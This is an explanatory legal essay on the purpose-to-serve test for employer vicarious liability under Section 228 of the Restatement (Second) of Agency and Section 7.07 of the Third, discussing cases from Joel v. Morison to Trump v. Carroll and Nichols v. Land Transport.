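# The purpose-to-serve test for employee acts in the Restatements of Agency

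## When an employer answers for an employee's wrong

In American law, an employer must pay for harm that an employee wrongfully does to someone else while acting within the scope of employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this doctrine respondeat superior (Latin for "let the superior answer"), and the main difficulty in applying it is deciding which acts fall within the scope of employment. Geistfeld (2024), in *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine*, reports that most American courts decide this largely by asking what the employee was trying to do. If the employee acted wholly for personal reasons, the act falls outside the scope and the employer owes nothing under this doctrine. The requirement that the employee meant, at least in part, to serve the employer is the purpose test, also called the motive test. Its two leading statements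 are Section 228 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency (1958) and Section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006).

Douglas (1929) gave an example of the doctrine. A coal merchant hires a driver to deliver coal in the merchant's truck. On the direct road to a customer's house a mile away, the driver carelessly injures a stranger. The stranger, the driver, or the merchant could bear the loss. Douglas observed that any common-law court would put it on the merchant.

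To win against the merchant, the stranger has to show that the driver was careless, that the driver was the merchant's employee, and that the delivery was within the scope of the job. Even a merchant who checked the driver's record and gave sound instructions is liable. This is vicarious liability, which is liability for another person's wrong without any fault of one's own. Direct liability is a separate claim for the merchant's own fault, such as hiring a driver with a known history of crashes. It is harder to prove, but Geistfeld notes that it can bring punitive damages if the employer's misconduct was flagrant.

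The employee stays liable even when the employer is liable too. In *Quarman v. Burnett*, an 1840 English case about a coachman who left his horses, the judges asked whether anyone besides the coachman was liable, "for the coachman certainly is" (reprinted in Wambaugh's old casebook on agency). Respondeat superior therefore gives the injured person a second defendant, usually a richer one. A teaching text on Open Casebook gives another practical reason to sue the company, which is that jurors may sympathize with the worker.

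### Employees and independent contractors

The doctrine belongs to agency law. An agent agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. The agreement need not be a contract, so a friend who runs an errand without pay can be an agent. An employee is an agent whose employer has the right to control how the work is done. Older cases use "master" and "servant" for employer and employee. An independent contractor agrees to do a job but decides how to do it, and whoever hires a contractor is ordinarily not vicariously liable for the contractor's wrongs.

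Two English cases in Wambaugh's collection show who counted as a servant. In *Martin v. Temperley* (1843) the defendant had hired two barges, and the men working them ran into the plaintiff's boat on the Thames. A statute limited his choice of crew to licensed watermen and their apprentices, about six thousand people, and he argued that men he could not freely choose were not his servants. The court disagreed. Justice Coleridge relied on four facts: the defendant had selected the men, he paid them, they were doing his work, and he controlled how they did it.

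*Reedie v. London and North Western Railway* (1849) had the opposite result. A railway company hired contractors to build a stretch of line, and the contractors' workmen let a stone fall from a viaduct, killing a man passing below. The company had kept the right to watch the work and dismiss incompetent workmen, but it was not liable because the careless men worked for the contractors.

Geistfeld draws the modern distinction between employees and contractors in much the same way. An employer must have the power to manage how the work gets done, but need not be using that power when the accident happens. The power to end the relationship is not enough, since anyone who hires a contractor has that.

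### The Restatements of Agency

American judges built these rules case by case in each state, and the results did not always match. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors, was founded in 1923. Its founding committee blamed the law's uncertainty partly on disagreement about fundamental principles, and its complexity on the many variations between jurisdictions. The committee proposed a "restatement", an orderly summary of the common law (the law that judges make in deciding cases), arranged by subject.

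A Restatement has numbered sections like a statute, but no legislature enacts it. The American Law Institute (2025) explains that drafters write Restatements for courts, in the voice of a judge announcing the law in a given case. The Institute adds that a Restatement may reflect the law as it stands or as a court might appropriately state it. The second option gives drafters some room to improve on the cases.

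According to Jenkins Law Library's *About the Restatements Series & Drafting*, an expert called the Reporter writes the first draft of a Restatement with the help of assistants. The draft goes to specialist advisers, then to the Institute's Council, and finally to the Institute's members, with many revisions along the way.

The finished text binds nobody until a court adopts it. Typically, a state's highest court cites a section in deciding a dispute and applies it as state law, which the state's lower courts must then follow. A court can adopt some sections and reject others. In 2006, for instance, the Michigan Supreme Court rejected a theory in the 1958 agency Restatement that would have widened employers' liability, because it feared the theory had no clear limits. A new edition does not repeal an old one, so a state whose courts adopted the 1958 wording keeps it until those courts decide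 otherwise. This is why two versions of the purpose test are in use at once.

Employees' torts (civil wrongs for which a court can award damages) were nearly a minor topic in the Restatements of Agency. DeMott, the Reporter for the third Restatement, recounts the history from the archives in *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine*. The first Reporter, Floyd Mechem, thought of agency mainly as a contract subject, and only 127 of the 2,191 pages in his treatise on agency dealt with a principal's liability for an agent's torts. When he and his advisers turned to employees' torts in 1928, they worked from typewritten suggestions by one of the advisers, Warren Seavey. Mechem died that December. Seavey took over, saw the first Restatement through to publication in 1933, and was the sole Reporter for the second, published in 1958. He was a torts scholar, comfortable with liability without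 fault, and in 1934 he predicted (wrongly, as DeMott points out) that tort law would move steadily in that direction. DeMott's Restatement followed in 2006 and dropped the words "master" and "servant".

### Frolics and detours

The purpose idea began with road accidents, long before any of these editions. In *Joel v. Morison* (1834), a horse and cart knocked down a man crossing Bishopsgate, a street in the City of London. Morison owned the cart, and one of his employees was driving it, with another inside. Their errand was in dispute. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *The “Scope of Employment” Problem* (2016) explains that the cart had no business in that neighborhood and had not gone there for weeks before or after the accident, so the men might have gone out of their way for purposes of their own.

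Morison, the employer, lost the case, in which Baron Parke, a judge of the Court of Exchequer, drew a distinction that courts still use. An employer was liable if his men were on his business and took a detour to call on a friend, but not if the driver had left that business altogether for "a frolic of his own".

Parke's words concern what the driver was doing, and only indirectly what he had in mind. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, later courts asked what the employee meant to accomplish by leaving the route. An employee who meant only to serve private ends was outside the scope of employment. An employee who also meant to get the employer's work done was within it, a rule that anticipates the phrase "at least in part" in the modern test. So was an employee who had finished the frolic and was heading back to work.

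A detour differs from a frolic only in degree. A delivery driver who stops for a late lunch and means to carry on to the next customer is on a detour. A driver who heads for a distant beach looks much more like someone on a frolic. The journey back is especially hard to classify. In *Mitchell v. Crassweller* (1853), a driver had finished the day's work and collected the key to the nearby stable. He then drove a fellow workman across London to Euston Square without his employers' knowledge, and ran over the plaintiff and his wife on the way back. The employers were not liable, although he was by then returning with their horse and cart. In *Bryan v. Bunis* (1924), a driver set off home for his dinner at noon when his orders were to take the truck back to the shop. The New York court remarked that the line between frolic and detour had been perplexing ever since Parke drew it.

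All of these drivers were merely careless. Courts had more trouble with deliberate harm, and in those cases they came to rely most on the employee's purpose. *The Liability of an Employer for the Wilful Torts of his Servants* (Brill, 1968) traces the change. Early judges often justified respondeat superior by supposing that the employer had impliedly commanded whatever the employee did. That was barely plausible for careless driving and much less so for an assault. So in *Wright v. Wilcox*, an 1838 New York case in which a driver whipped up his horses while a small boy was climbing onto the ice wagon and the boy fell under a wheel, the court treated wilfulness as the dividing line. It held the employer not liable because the driver had apparently acted by design.

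Courts did not keep to that line. In 1851 the Illinois court in *Tuller v. Voght* stated the exemption more narrowly, saying that at common law an employer was not liable for wilful trespasses that did not further the employer's business. The leading English case, *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), involved two bus drivers competing for passengers. The defendant's driver deliberately pulled across the road to block the other bus, which overturned. The trial judge told the jury that the company was liable if its driver, however irritated and reckless, was acting in the course of his employment and doing what he believed to be in the company's interests. The jury found for the plaintiff, and the higher court upheld the verdict. Justice Willes pointed out that the company employed the driver to win fares from its rivals as well as to drive.

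By then, according to Brill, courts already considered time, place and purpose in ordinary negligence cases, and they applied the same factors to deliberate wrongs. In two American cases from 1927, purpose alone decided whether the employer was liable. In one, a night watchman at a tobacco warehouse shot a man he wrongly took for a trespasser, and his employer was liable because the watchman was trying to guard the warehouse. In the other, a railway station agent shot someone who had complained that the station was not open. Brill cites that case for the rule that an employee who acts from personal spite is outside the scope of employment, even during working hours and at the workplace.

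### The agent as an extension of the principal

Many of the usual reasons for respondeat superior don't explain why an employee's purpose should matter to a person the employee has shot. Brill lists several: the employer controls the employee, benefits from the work, will hire more carefully if bad hires are expensive, and can spread the loss through insurance and slightly higher prices. The victim needs compensation just as much if the employee acted out of spite as if the employee meant to serve the employer. The benefit argument comes closest to the purpose test, but an act meant to serve the employer may not benefit it at all and may get it sued.

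The reason that does fit is usually called the identification rationale. An agent, in DeMott's phrase, acts as "an extension of the principal", so what the agent does for the principal counts as the principal's own act. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* compares using an agent to using a technology, since both let people do more than they could with their own hands. Without agency law, the consequences would fall on the agent, and the law sends them back to the person who chose to use one. A coal merchant who drove the truck carelessly would have to pay for the damage, and hiring a driver should not remove that liability.

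The purpose test follows fairly directly. A driver who delivers coal badly is still delivering the merchant's coal, but one who climbs out to settle a private quarrel is not acting on the merchant's behalf, so the law has no basis for holding the merchant responsible. The 2006 Restatement gives the same reasoning, saying it would be "neither fair nor true-to-life" to treat such an employee as the employer's representative.

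Oliver Wendell Holmes, the judge and legal historian, thought it was a fiction to treat employer and employee as one person, since they are plainly two. In writings of 1881 and 1891, he traced the idea to ancient rules that made the head of a household answer for his slaves, and argued that the rules remained after the slavery that once explained them had ended. Common sense, he wrote, is opposed to "making one man pay for another man's wrong" unless the first man caused the wrong in a way the law would ordinarily recognize. Seavey replied in 1920 that Holmes made too much of the fictions, since judicial good sense and the needs of commerce could explain the results of the cases, though this defends the results better than the fiction. Modern agency lawyers have largely conceded Holmes's point about the fiction. The 2006 Restatement affirms that principal and agent keep separate legal personalities,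 and Dalley writes that the literal doctrine of a merged identity has no supporters left. She would base liability on the foreseeable consequences of choosing to use an agent.

The legal scholar Daniel Harris still defends the idea of extension. Harris (2024), in *The US Supreme Court Illuminates the Basis of Vicarious Liability*, describes vicarious liability as a principal's responsibility for a "voluntarily expanded legal self", and denies that its real purpose is to reach a deep pocket. His best argument, which Geistfeld quotes from an earlier article, is that if employers were liable only for wrongs they had authorized, a corporation could avoid all liability by ordering its agents to behave carefully and lawfully, since every wrong would then be unauthorized. Corporations would answer only for what they officially meant to do, even though human beings must answer for what they do regardless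 of their good intentions. English judges recognized this problem early. In *Turberville v. Stampe* (1697), an employee lit a fire that spread to a neighbor's property, and Chief Justice Holt held the employer liable despite the employer's protest that the man had ignored instructions on how to light it.

This is a good answer to Holmes for corporations, because a corporation can act only through agents. It is weaker for the coal merchant, who is a separate human being and would remain liable for his own careless driving. It also doesn't explain why an employer should be liable only for acts the employee meant to serve it. An ordinary person is liable for harm done out of spite as well as zeal, so equal treatment alone might make the railway liable for its station agent's shooting. To excuse the railway, one has to add that the agent, in shooting from spite, was not acting as the railway,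 and that step depends on the identification idea that Holmes rejected.

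## The 1958 rule: what Section 228 requires and how purpose is proved

Seavey's 1958 Restatement made that step an express condition of the employer's liability. Under Section 228(1), which Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* reprints, an employee's conduct is within the scope of employment "if, but only if" it meets four requirements:

- The conduct is of a kind that belongs to the employee's job.
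- It takes place substantially within the hours and places that the employer has authorized.
- It is "actuated, at least in part, by a purpose to serve the master".
- If the employee intentionally used force against someone, the force was "not unexpectable" by the employer.

Section 228(2) states much the same test in the negative. Conduct is outside the scope of employment if it differs in kind from what the employer authorized, goes far beyond the authorized time or place, or is "too little actuated by a purpose to serve the master". The words "too little" are not in subsection (1), and judges still disagree about them. An act done partly for the employer seems to pass subsection (1), yet it might fail subsection (2) if serving the employer was too small a part of the employee's purpose.

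Section 228 joins its four requirements with "and", so an injured person who proves only three of them loses. A station agent who shoots a customer out of spite may be at work, during working hours, and in the middle of a dispute about the station, but the railway owes nothing under Section 228. Under comment a to Section 235, even an authorized act that looks to everyone like the employer's business is outside the scope of employment if the employee has no purpose to serve the employer. For example, if a bouncer throws a man out of a bar only because the man owes him money, the bar would have a good defense, even though an onlooker would think the bouncer was doing his job.

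Courts began using the 1958 text fairly quickly. Minnesota's highest court was applying Sections 228 and 229 by 1968, in *Kasner v. Gage*. The American Law Institute (ALI) now describes the 1958 edition as out of print and "completely superseded" in its catalogue entry for *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), but many courts still use the old rule. Supreme Court Justice Sotomayor cited Section 228 in a dissent in February 2026, according to ALI's *Sotomayor Dissent Cites Restatement 2d of Agency* (2026).

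### Kind of work, time and place, and force

An act can meet the first requirement even if the employer did not authorize it, because Section 229 extends the requirement to acts "of the same general nature" as the authorized work and to acts "incidental" to that work. Section 229(2) lists ten facts to consider in deciding whether an unauthorized act qualifies. Four concern how the act compares with the job: whether such employees commonly do it, how much it resembles the authorized work, how far it departs from the normal method, and whether the employer had reason to expect it. Five concern the setting, including the time, place and purpose of the act, the earlier relations between employer and employee, how the employer divides work among its staff, whether the act belongs to the business and to anyone's job in it, and whether the employer supplied the instrument that caused the harm. The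 last is whether the act is "seriously criminal". Section 229 assigns no weights to these facts. Because purpose is among them, an employee's motive can count under this requirement as well as under the separate purpose requirement.

*Trump v. Carroll* (Blackburne-Rigsby, 2023), a decision of the District of Columbia's highest local court, gives an example of an incidental act. A police officer had to carry his service revolver even outside his shift. It went off as he unholstered it at a social gathering, and the District was liable because unholstering a gun is incidental to carrying one.

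The limits on time and place are loose, since the conduct need only fall "substantially" within them. They are hardest to apply to employees who are always on duty, such as police officers. In those cases, the District's courts ask whether the officer was actually engaged in police work, which comes close to asking about purpose. They found the District not liable for an assault by an officer in civilian clothes who had been attending to personal business. In another case, an off-duty officer in civilian clothes joined a fight in which people were attacking fellow officers and bouncers, and the court thought a reasonable jury could hold the District liable.

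The requirement about force applies only to intentional force, and Section 245 expands on it. Some states treat force as expectable only if the employer hired the person for work that involves force, such as guarding. The D.C. court rejected that limit and asks whether the employer could have foreseen the force. It applies the same test to intentional wrongs that involve no force, such as defamation, and called this a broader reading of the Restatement. Associate Judge McLeese, who dissented in part, agreed with the result but pointed out that this reading narrows employers' liability. Section 229 lists the employer's reason to expect an act as one of ten facts to consider, but the court had made it a requirement.

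### How Trump v. Carroll reached the D.C. court

In June 2019 *New York* magazine published an excerpt from a book in which the writer E. Jean Carroll described Donald Trump sexually assaulting her in a department store in the 1990s. Trump, then president, denied it in a public statement that day, to reporters the next day, and in an interview with *The Hill* two days later. He suggested that she wanted to sell her book. Carroll sued him for defamation that November.

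In most lawsuits the injured person wants the act to be within the scope of employment, because that makes the employer liable too. In this one the defendant wanted it, because of a federal statute called the Westfall Act. Congress passed the Act in 1988 in response to *Westfall v. Erwin*, a Supreme Court decision from the same year. The Second Circuit's *Carroll v. Trump* (2025) recounts that under that decision a federal employee could escape a tort suit only by showing both that the act was within the scope of employment and that it involved the exercise of discretion. Congress removed the discretion requirement, so only the scope requirement remained.

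Under the Act, if the Attorney General certifies that the employee was acting within the scope of employment, the United States replaces the employee as defendant, and a suit that began in state court moves to federal court. If the Attorney General refuses, the employee can ask the court to certify instead, at any time before trial. The government's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Mooppan, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) explains that a judge can also review the Attorney General's certificate and reject the substitution, but the plaintiff must show that the certificate is wrong.

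For most torts, the plaintiff ends up suing a richer defendant, because the United States has agreed by statute to pay for many wrongs its employees commit. That agreement does not cover defamation, so if the United States took Trump's place, Carroll's case would end and she would recover nothing.

Attorney General William Barr's delegate certified in September 2020 that Trump had acted within the scope of his office. The federal trial judge rejected the substitution on two grounds, that a president is not a government employee under the Act and that the statements were outside the scope of his office in any case. In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected the first ground. The second depended on District of Columbia law, which the court found unclear, so it referred the question to the D.C. Court of Appeals.

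Eight judges of that court heard the case and confirmed that the District follows Section 228, though they read parts of it generously. They declined to adopt a rival approach under which a business is liable for any tort that is a fair risk of its operations. They did not decide whether Trump had acted within the scope of his employment, because in the District the factfinder, usually a jury, ordinarily decides that question. They also refused to rule that an elected official who talks to the press is always acting within the scope of employment. Much of the opinion concerns the purpose requirement, which the court divided into the employee's state of mind, the amount of purpose that suffices, and the time at which the employee must have it.

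### Whose view of the act counts

The test depends on the employee's actual motive. The D.C. court had described the test for scope of employment as objective in *Weinberg v. Johnson* (1986), where a laundromat employee shot a customer after an argument over missing shirts. The judges in *Trump v. Carroll* disavowed that description, relying on comment a to Section 235, under which "the state of the servant's mind" is what matters and outward conduct is important only as evidence of it.

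The motive does not have to be reasonable either. Blackburne-Rigsby distinguished this test from the partly subjective ones elsewhere in tort law, which require a person to hold a belief that is also reasonable. A store guard who thinks that beating a suspected thief will help the store is wrong about the store's interests, but he does mean to serve them. The watchman who shot a supposed trespasser in 1927 made a similar mistake.

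Motives are hard to prove, and courts allow almost any kind of evidence about them. The employee can testify, but the jury can disbelieve the testimony. If the employee and the victim had quarreled before, the jury may infer that the job only gave the employee a chance to settle a grievance. If they were strangers who argued over something at work, the jury can more easily infer that the employee was acting for the employer. Comment a to Section 235 also permits an inference in the injured person's favor when the employee did an authorized kind of act at an authorized time and place. But comment f to Section 245 treats outrageous conduct, or punishment far out of proportion to the needs of the employer's business, as evidence that the employee had stopped acting for the employer.

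None of these signs is conclusive. The D.C. judges warned that an act, especially one the employer had forbidden, can look personal out of context when it was a response to something at work. An employee who loses his temper with a difficult customer may also be trying to protect the employer's money.

In practice, juries decide the subjective question of purpose mostly from outward facts, and an objective test would often give the same answer. The two tests give different answers when the employee's own account is believable and unexpected. If the bouncer admits that he threw the man out over the debt, the act can fall outside the scope of employment even though everything else about it looked like work.

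That gives the employee's account a good deal of weight, and the employee may have reasons to slant it. In an ordinary case, the employee is liable whatever the motive, but might claim a purely personal one to stay on good terms with the employer, who would then owe nothing. Blackburne-Rigsby recognized that temptation in a footnote, along with the opposite one that the Westfall Act creates. A federal employee who persuades the court that he was serving the government escapes personal liability. If the claim is for defamation, the injured person then gets nothing.

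The Act therefore reverses the parties' usual positions. In an ordinary case, the injured person argues that the employee was serving the employer, and the employer denies it. Here Carroll, the injured person, had to argue that Trump spoke for himself, while Trump and the government argued that he spoke for his employer.

The court responded by letting the factfinder hear evidence about such incentives in either direction. This precaution is sensible but limited. Evidence that an employee had something to gain is a reason to give the testimony less weight, but it does not reveal the real motive. Once the testimony is set aside, the jury has only the same circumstantial evidence as before.

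### How much purpose is enough

People rarely act from one motive. A driver may speed partly to finish the deliveries and partly to get home for a ball game, and Section 228 would put the speeding within the scope of employment. Under comment b to Section 236, an act can be within the scope even if the employee's main motive is selfish. In an earlier case, the D.C. court accepted that an employer may have to pay even if the employee was also acting out of revenge. In another, *Brown v. Argenbright Security* (2001), it said that most sexual assaults probably have purely personal motives, but that an employee who commits one could still be acting partly for the employer.

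This standard is easy to meet, but the majority in *Trump v. Carroll* made it slightly harder by keeping the "too little actuated" language of Section 228(2). After finding that the employee had some purpose to serve the employer, the jury must decide whether that purpose was more than insignificant. The court set no threshold, leaving juries to weigh the evidence and decide whether holding the employer liable is "sensible" given how strongly the employee meant to serve the employer. Suppose a salesman drives two hundred miles to see his girlfriend, drops off a brochure at a customer's office on the way, and hits a cyclist. He had some purpose to serve his employer, but a jury in the District could find that it was too little.

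McLeese would have rejected the phrase. He thought it confusing because it contradicts "at least in part", and noted that the 2006 Restatement had dropped it for that reason. That Restatement excludes conduct that the employee does not intend to serve "any purpose of the employer". McLeese also found almost no support for the phrase elsewhere. Courts in Montana, Utah, Michigan and New York ask whether the employee had any motive to serve the employer, or whether the motives were wholly personal. He found no pattern jury instruction that told jurors to excuse an employer because the employee's purpose to serve it, though real, was too small. In the District, cases going back to 1895 had described the excluded acts as those done solely for the employee's own ends.

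A few earlier decisions supported the majority. In 1990, a Wisconsin court treated conduct as outside the scope of employment if it was too little actuated by a purpose to serve the employer or was entirely personal. Courts in Texas and Indiana had asked whether the employee was serving the employer to "an appreciable extent", which suggests that some small purposes do not count.

The phrase "to any appreciable extent" also appears in comment b to Section 236, which McLeese quoted against the majority. Under that comment, an employer can be liable if the purpose of serving its business moves the employee to that extent. McLeese took this to mean that any real purpose is enough. But a purpose too slight to be appreciable would fail his test too, and it isn't obvious how often a jury would find a purpose appreciable but insignificant, so the two sides may be closer on results than their opinions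 suggest.

The majority and McLeese disagree more about what to tell a jury, and here McLeese has the better argument. Jurors can decide whether an employee was trying to serve the employer because that is a question of fact. But the majority gave them no standard for deciding whether a small purpose to serve makes it "sensible" to charge the employer, which is a question about who ought to pay. Two juries might agree on all the facts and still reach different verdicts about the salesman's employer.

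### When the employee must have the purpose

Motives can also change during an encounter. In *Argenbright*, an employee searched someone he suspected of stealing merchandise. He began the search because he believed his employer's interests were at stake, but it allegedly turned into an assault. The court thought a jury should decide when, if ever, his own desires became his motive.

A jury may consider any relevant evidence of what the employee intended, however long before or after the act it dates from. There is little dispute about this rule, and all eight judges accepted it. It matters in a case like Carroll's, where the defendant made three statements on different occasions and may have had different reasons for each.

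The disagreement is over when the employee must actually have the purpose. The majority held that, if the facts warrant it, having the purpose in the moments leading up to the wrong is enough, even if the employee does not have it at the exact instant of the wrong. Blackburne-Rigsby reasoned that Section 228 refers to the employee's "conduct", which is broader than the single wrongful act, and that looking only at a split second could unfairly let employers escape liability. The majority would not consider the entire course of conduct, an approach it associated with the 2006 Restatement and thought would make employers liable too often.

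McLeese read the text more strictly. Section 228(1) covers conduct if "it" is actuated by a purpose to serve the employer, and he took "it" to be the wrongful act. His reading is supported by comment f to Section 245, under which an employer is not liable when the employee had no intent to act on its behalf, even if the trouble began while the employee was working and the work made the employee angry. He also cited a 1948 assault case in which a federal court looked to the moment when the employee "struck the blow".

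McLeese conceded that some of the District's later cases were hard to reconcile with this. In the laundromat case, the court had extended the purpose requirement to cover any intentional tort that arose from a dispute the employee had originally taken up for the employer. McLeese had doubts about that expansion, and he thought the majority had now changed it. The majority required the purpose to exist in the "moments" before the wrong, which no earlier case had mentioned, and it no longer seemed to require a dispute about work.

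McLeese gave an example without the dispute. An employee drives to a customer's street with a delivery, gets out of the car and starts walking toward the house. On the way he happens to see someone against whom he has held a personal grudge for years, goes over and punches him in the face. The employee had been serving his employer a moment earlier. McLeese argued that under the majority's approach, a court could treat the punch as within the scope of employment if the employer could have foreseen that an employee might get into a personal fight while at work.

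The majority has a possible reply. It said that an earlier purpose can suffice "when warranted by the factual context", and it spoke of cases where something about the employer's business prompted the conduct and then ceased to play a part. The theft did that in *Argenbright*. The delivery contributed to the punch only by putting the employee on the same street as his enemy, and the court insisted elsewhere in the opinion that mere opportunity is not enough. A jury could reject liability on that ground. But the majority never made such a causal link a firm condition of its timing rule, so McLeese's reading of the rule is fair.

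McLeese's own rule handles the punch easily but has more trouble with the search. If the searcher's motive turned personal a second before the assault, the employer would owe nothing, even though it had put him in a position to search people and he had begun the search on its behalf. The victim's claim would depend on pinpointing a change of motive that only the searcher experienced. McLeese called his view "somewhat tentative". His rule is easier to reconcile with the text than the majority's, but purpose is harder to prove under it.

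### What became of Carroll's case

The Second Circuit sent the case back to the trial court in April 2023 to apply the clarified law to Trump's statements, but the trial court never did. In July the Justice Department, by then under Attorney General Merrick Garland, told the judge that it would not certify the statements as within the scope of Trump's office, citing the D.C. decision and new facts. Trump could have asked the judge to certify them but chose not to. The judge had already found him liable when a jury awarded Carroll $83.3 million in January 2024.

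Trump appealed, and returned to the presidency a year later. On April 11, 2025, the Justice Department under Attorney General Pam Bondi certified the statements again, and the government and Trump asked the appeals court to make the United States the defendant. The Second Circuit refused in June and gave its reasons in August. The judges reasoned that the certificate moves a case out of state court, and the Act requires that move to happen before trial, so the certificate must come before trial too. They added that both Trump and the government had given up the point in 2023, and that it would be unfair to undo five years of litigation and leave Carroll with no claim. Even if the request had been timely, they said, an appeals court could not have granted it without sending the case back for fact-finding about scope.

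In April 2026 the full Second Circuit declined to rehear the case. Judge Menashi dissented, objecting in the *Carroll v. Trump* rehearing opinions that it was odd to hold that Bondi could not reverse Garland's refusal when Garland had himself reversed Barr's certificate. Mooppan and colleagues petitioned the Supreme Court in July. They argue that the Act sets a deadline only for moving a case out of state court, and that Barr met it in 2020. Trump filed his own petition, which relies on presidential immunity, according to Whitehurst and Neumeister (2026) in *Trump and DOJ ask Supreme Court to toss $83 million defamation verdict*. In June the Court had refused to hear his appeal from a separate $5 million verdict for Carroll for sexual abuse and defamation. The Supreme Court's docket in *United States, Petitioner v. E. Jean Carroll, et al* (2026) lists the government's petition for the justices'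 conference of December 4, 2026.

No jury has considered whether Trump meant to serve the government when he denied Carroll's accusation. The one judge who ruled on scope of employment did so in 2020, and the Second Circuit set that decision aside. In its petition, the government describes the statements as a defense of the president's character and fitness for office, made through the White House press office and on the White House lawn. Those facts would be relevant under Section 228, but under comment a to Section 235 they are only evidence of purpose.

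In its footnote on incentives, the D.C. court warned about employees who misdescribe their own motives. An employer's account of why its employee acted deserves the same caution. In Carroll's case, the employer changed its position on the same 2019 statements and then changed it back, under three Attorneys General. Changes in the law and the evidence may explain some of that, and the Department gave them as its reasons in 2023.

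### A case decided on purpose alone

A fight between two drivers is a better example of a completed application of Section 228. On November 11, 1996, Robert Nichols was driving a pickup truck west along Route 9 in eastern Maine. Oscar Gonzalez, who was driving a tractor-trailer for the Land Transport Corporation, followed him too closely and tried several times to pass where passing was illegal, nearly causing a collision. Nichols twice made an obscene gesture. When both stopped at a red light in Brewer, Gonzalez got out and attacked Nichols with a rubber-coated metal cable. Nichols was briefly winning the fight but then fell, and Gonzalez stabbed him in the thigh. A criminal court later convicted Gonzalez of aggravated assault.

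Nichols sued the trucking company in federal court. The court had to apply Maine law, which follows Section 228. The magistrate judge ruled for the company without a trial. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maine, agreed in *Nichols v. Land Transport Corp.*, an opinion by Lipez (2000).

Nichols could make a respectable case on some of Section 228(1)'s requirements. Gonzalez was out in the company's truck on company business, so time and place probably favored Nichols. Whether a trucking company should expect its drivers to get into fights is debatable, and Nichols argued that a jury should decide it. The kind-of-work requirement was harder for him because Gonzalez was employed to drive, not to stab people, though the quarrel had grown out of the driving. The court found no evidence that Gonzalez had been trying to serve Land Transport when he attacked, and it decided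 the case on that ground without ruling on the other requirements.

Nichols barely disputed this. He argued that purpose should not matter, and that an employer should be liable for an assault that arises from a job-related dispute at roughly the time and place of the job. Courts in Florida, Minnesota, Arkansas and California had said much the same. Lipez replied that those courts had rejected Section 228(1)(c) rather than applied it. Comment f to Section 245 described a situation almost identical to Nichols's, in which an employee becomes angry because of events at work and then acts for himself. Maine's courts had not ruled on the point, but the First Circuit saw no reason to think they would depart from the Restatement's text.

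The court found a close match in *Kuehn v. White*, a 1979 Washington case. There too, a truck driver drove recklessly, another motorist made what the trucker took to be a rude gesture, and the trucker beat him, this time with a two-foot metal pipe. The Washington court ruled for the trucking company without a trial because the driver had acted from personal anger.

Before the assault, Gonzalez may have been overtaking recklessly to deliver his load sooner. If he had hit Nichols's pickup then, Land Transport would have had little chance of arguing that he was on business of his own. The London bus driver in *Limpus* deliberately blocked a rival, and his employer still had to pay because he was competing for passengers. Once Gonzalez climbed down from the cab with a cable in his hand, nothing he did could get the load to its destination any faster. A company can therefore be liable when a driver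 injures someone by driving aggressively, but not when he assaults them at a traffic light a minute later, even if the assault does more harm.

It is less clear how the D.C. majority would treat Gonzalez. He was driving for Land Transport moments before the attack, and on McLeese's reading of the timing rule, that could be enough to send the question of purpose to a jury. Lipez concluded in a footnote that an earlier version of the District's law, from the laundromat case, would not have helped Nichols. The laundromat employee's quarrel began while he was arguing on the laundromat's behalf about the customer's shirts, whereas Gonzalez started his confrontation solely on his own behalf.

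## The 2006 rule: Section 7.07 and the independent course of conduct

DeMott's 2006 Restatement replaced Section 228 with a shorter rule, Section 7.07. The 1958 edition had spread respondeat superior over many neighboring sections. Employer-Employee Law's *Section 24 Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2008) describes those sections as similar but not identical, and so likely to cause confusion. The Reporter's Notes to Section 7.07 list thirteen old sections that it consolidates, including Sections 228 and 229.

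Subsection (2) of the rule in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) is the core of the new rule. Its first sentence puts two things within the scope of employment: work that the employer has assigned, and a "course of conduct subject to the employer's control". Its second sentence excludes an act if the employee was following an independent course of conduct and did not mean it to serve "any purpose of the employer".

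### The two sentences of Section 7.07(2)

Most ordinary accidents happen during assigned work. A coal driver on a delivery is performing assigned work whether he drives well or badly. Under comment c, carelessness, mistakes and disregard of the employer's instructions do not by themselves take an employee outside the scope of employment. Section 8.09 requires employees to follow lawful instructions, so a driver who speeds against orders and hits someone wrongs his employer as well as the injured person, but the employer still has to pay that person.

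Under Section 7.07, an employee can act within the scope of employment without doing assigned work, if the conduct is subject to the employer's control. Suppose a warehouse worker on a break drives a company forklift to the canteen, under site rules that fix the speed and the route. Going to lunch isn't assigned work, but the drive is probably a course of conduct subject to the employer's control.

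Subsection (3) also refers to control, defining employees, paid or unpaid, by the principal's right to control how they work. That definition concerns the whole relationship, while the reference to control in subsection (2) concerns what the employee was doing at the time. In the student case note *Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering, Inc. and the Role of Control*, Potts calls these general and specific control and argues that Arizona's courts had confused the two for decades.

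In *Tiffany Vargas et al. v. Riverbend Management LLC*, Horton (2024) explained for Maine's highest court that an act is outside the scope of employment if it is neither assigned work nor subject to the employer's control. On that reading, a purpose to serve the employer is not enough by itself. If a cashier on holiday recognizes a man who once stole from the store and tackles him in the street, she may be trying to help the store, but she is not doing its work and it has no control over her.

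The exclusion also has two parts. The employee must have embarked on an independent course of conduct, and must not have meant it to serve any purpose of the employer. Read literally, this means that a personal motive does not take an act outside the scope of employment if the act is still part of the job. A driver who speeds on his coal delivery round purely because he enjoys it would remain within the scope of employment, because he is still making deliveries.

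Comment b is harder to reconcile with that reading. Under the comment, an employee does not represent the employer if his sole intention in committing a tort is to further his own purposes. That could include the speeding driver if one considers only why he was speeding, not why he was on the road. The illustrations to comment c mostly fit the literal reading better.

### The drafters' reasons

Comment b gives most of the explanation for the new wording. The drafters thought the old limits of time and place were a poor fit for managers, professionals and many other modern employees. These employees often deal with outsiders on the employer's behalf while away from its premises, and they may not be doing assigned work continuously. For example, a sales director might write to a client from her kitchen at eleven at night and falsely accuse a competitor of fraud. Writing to clients is plainly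 part of her job, even though her authorized hours and places are hard to define.

According to Geistfeld, once people work from home throughout the day, the time and place of an act are poor evidence of whether it belongs to the job, so the purpose test depends mostly on the employee's motive.

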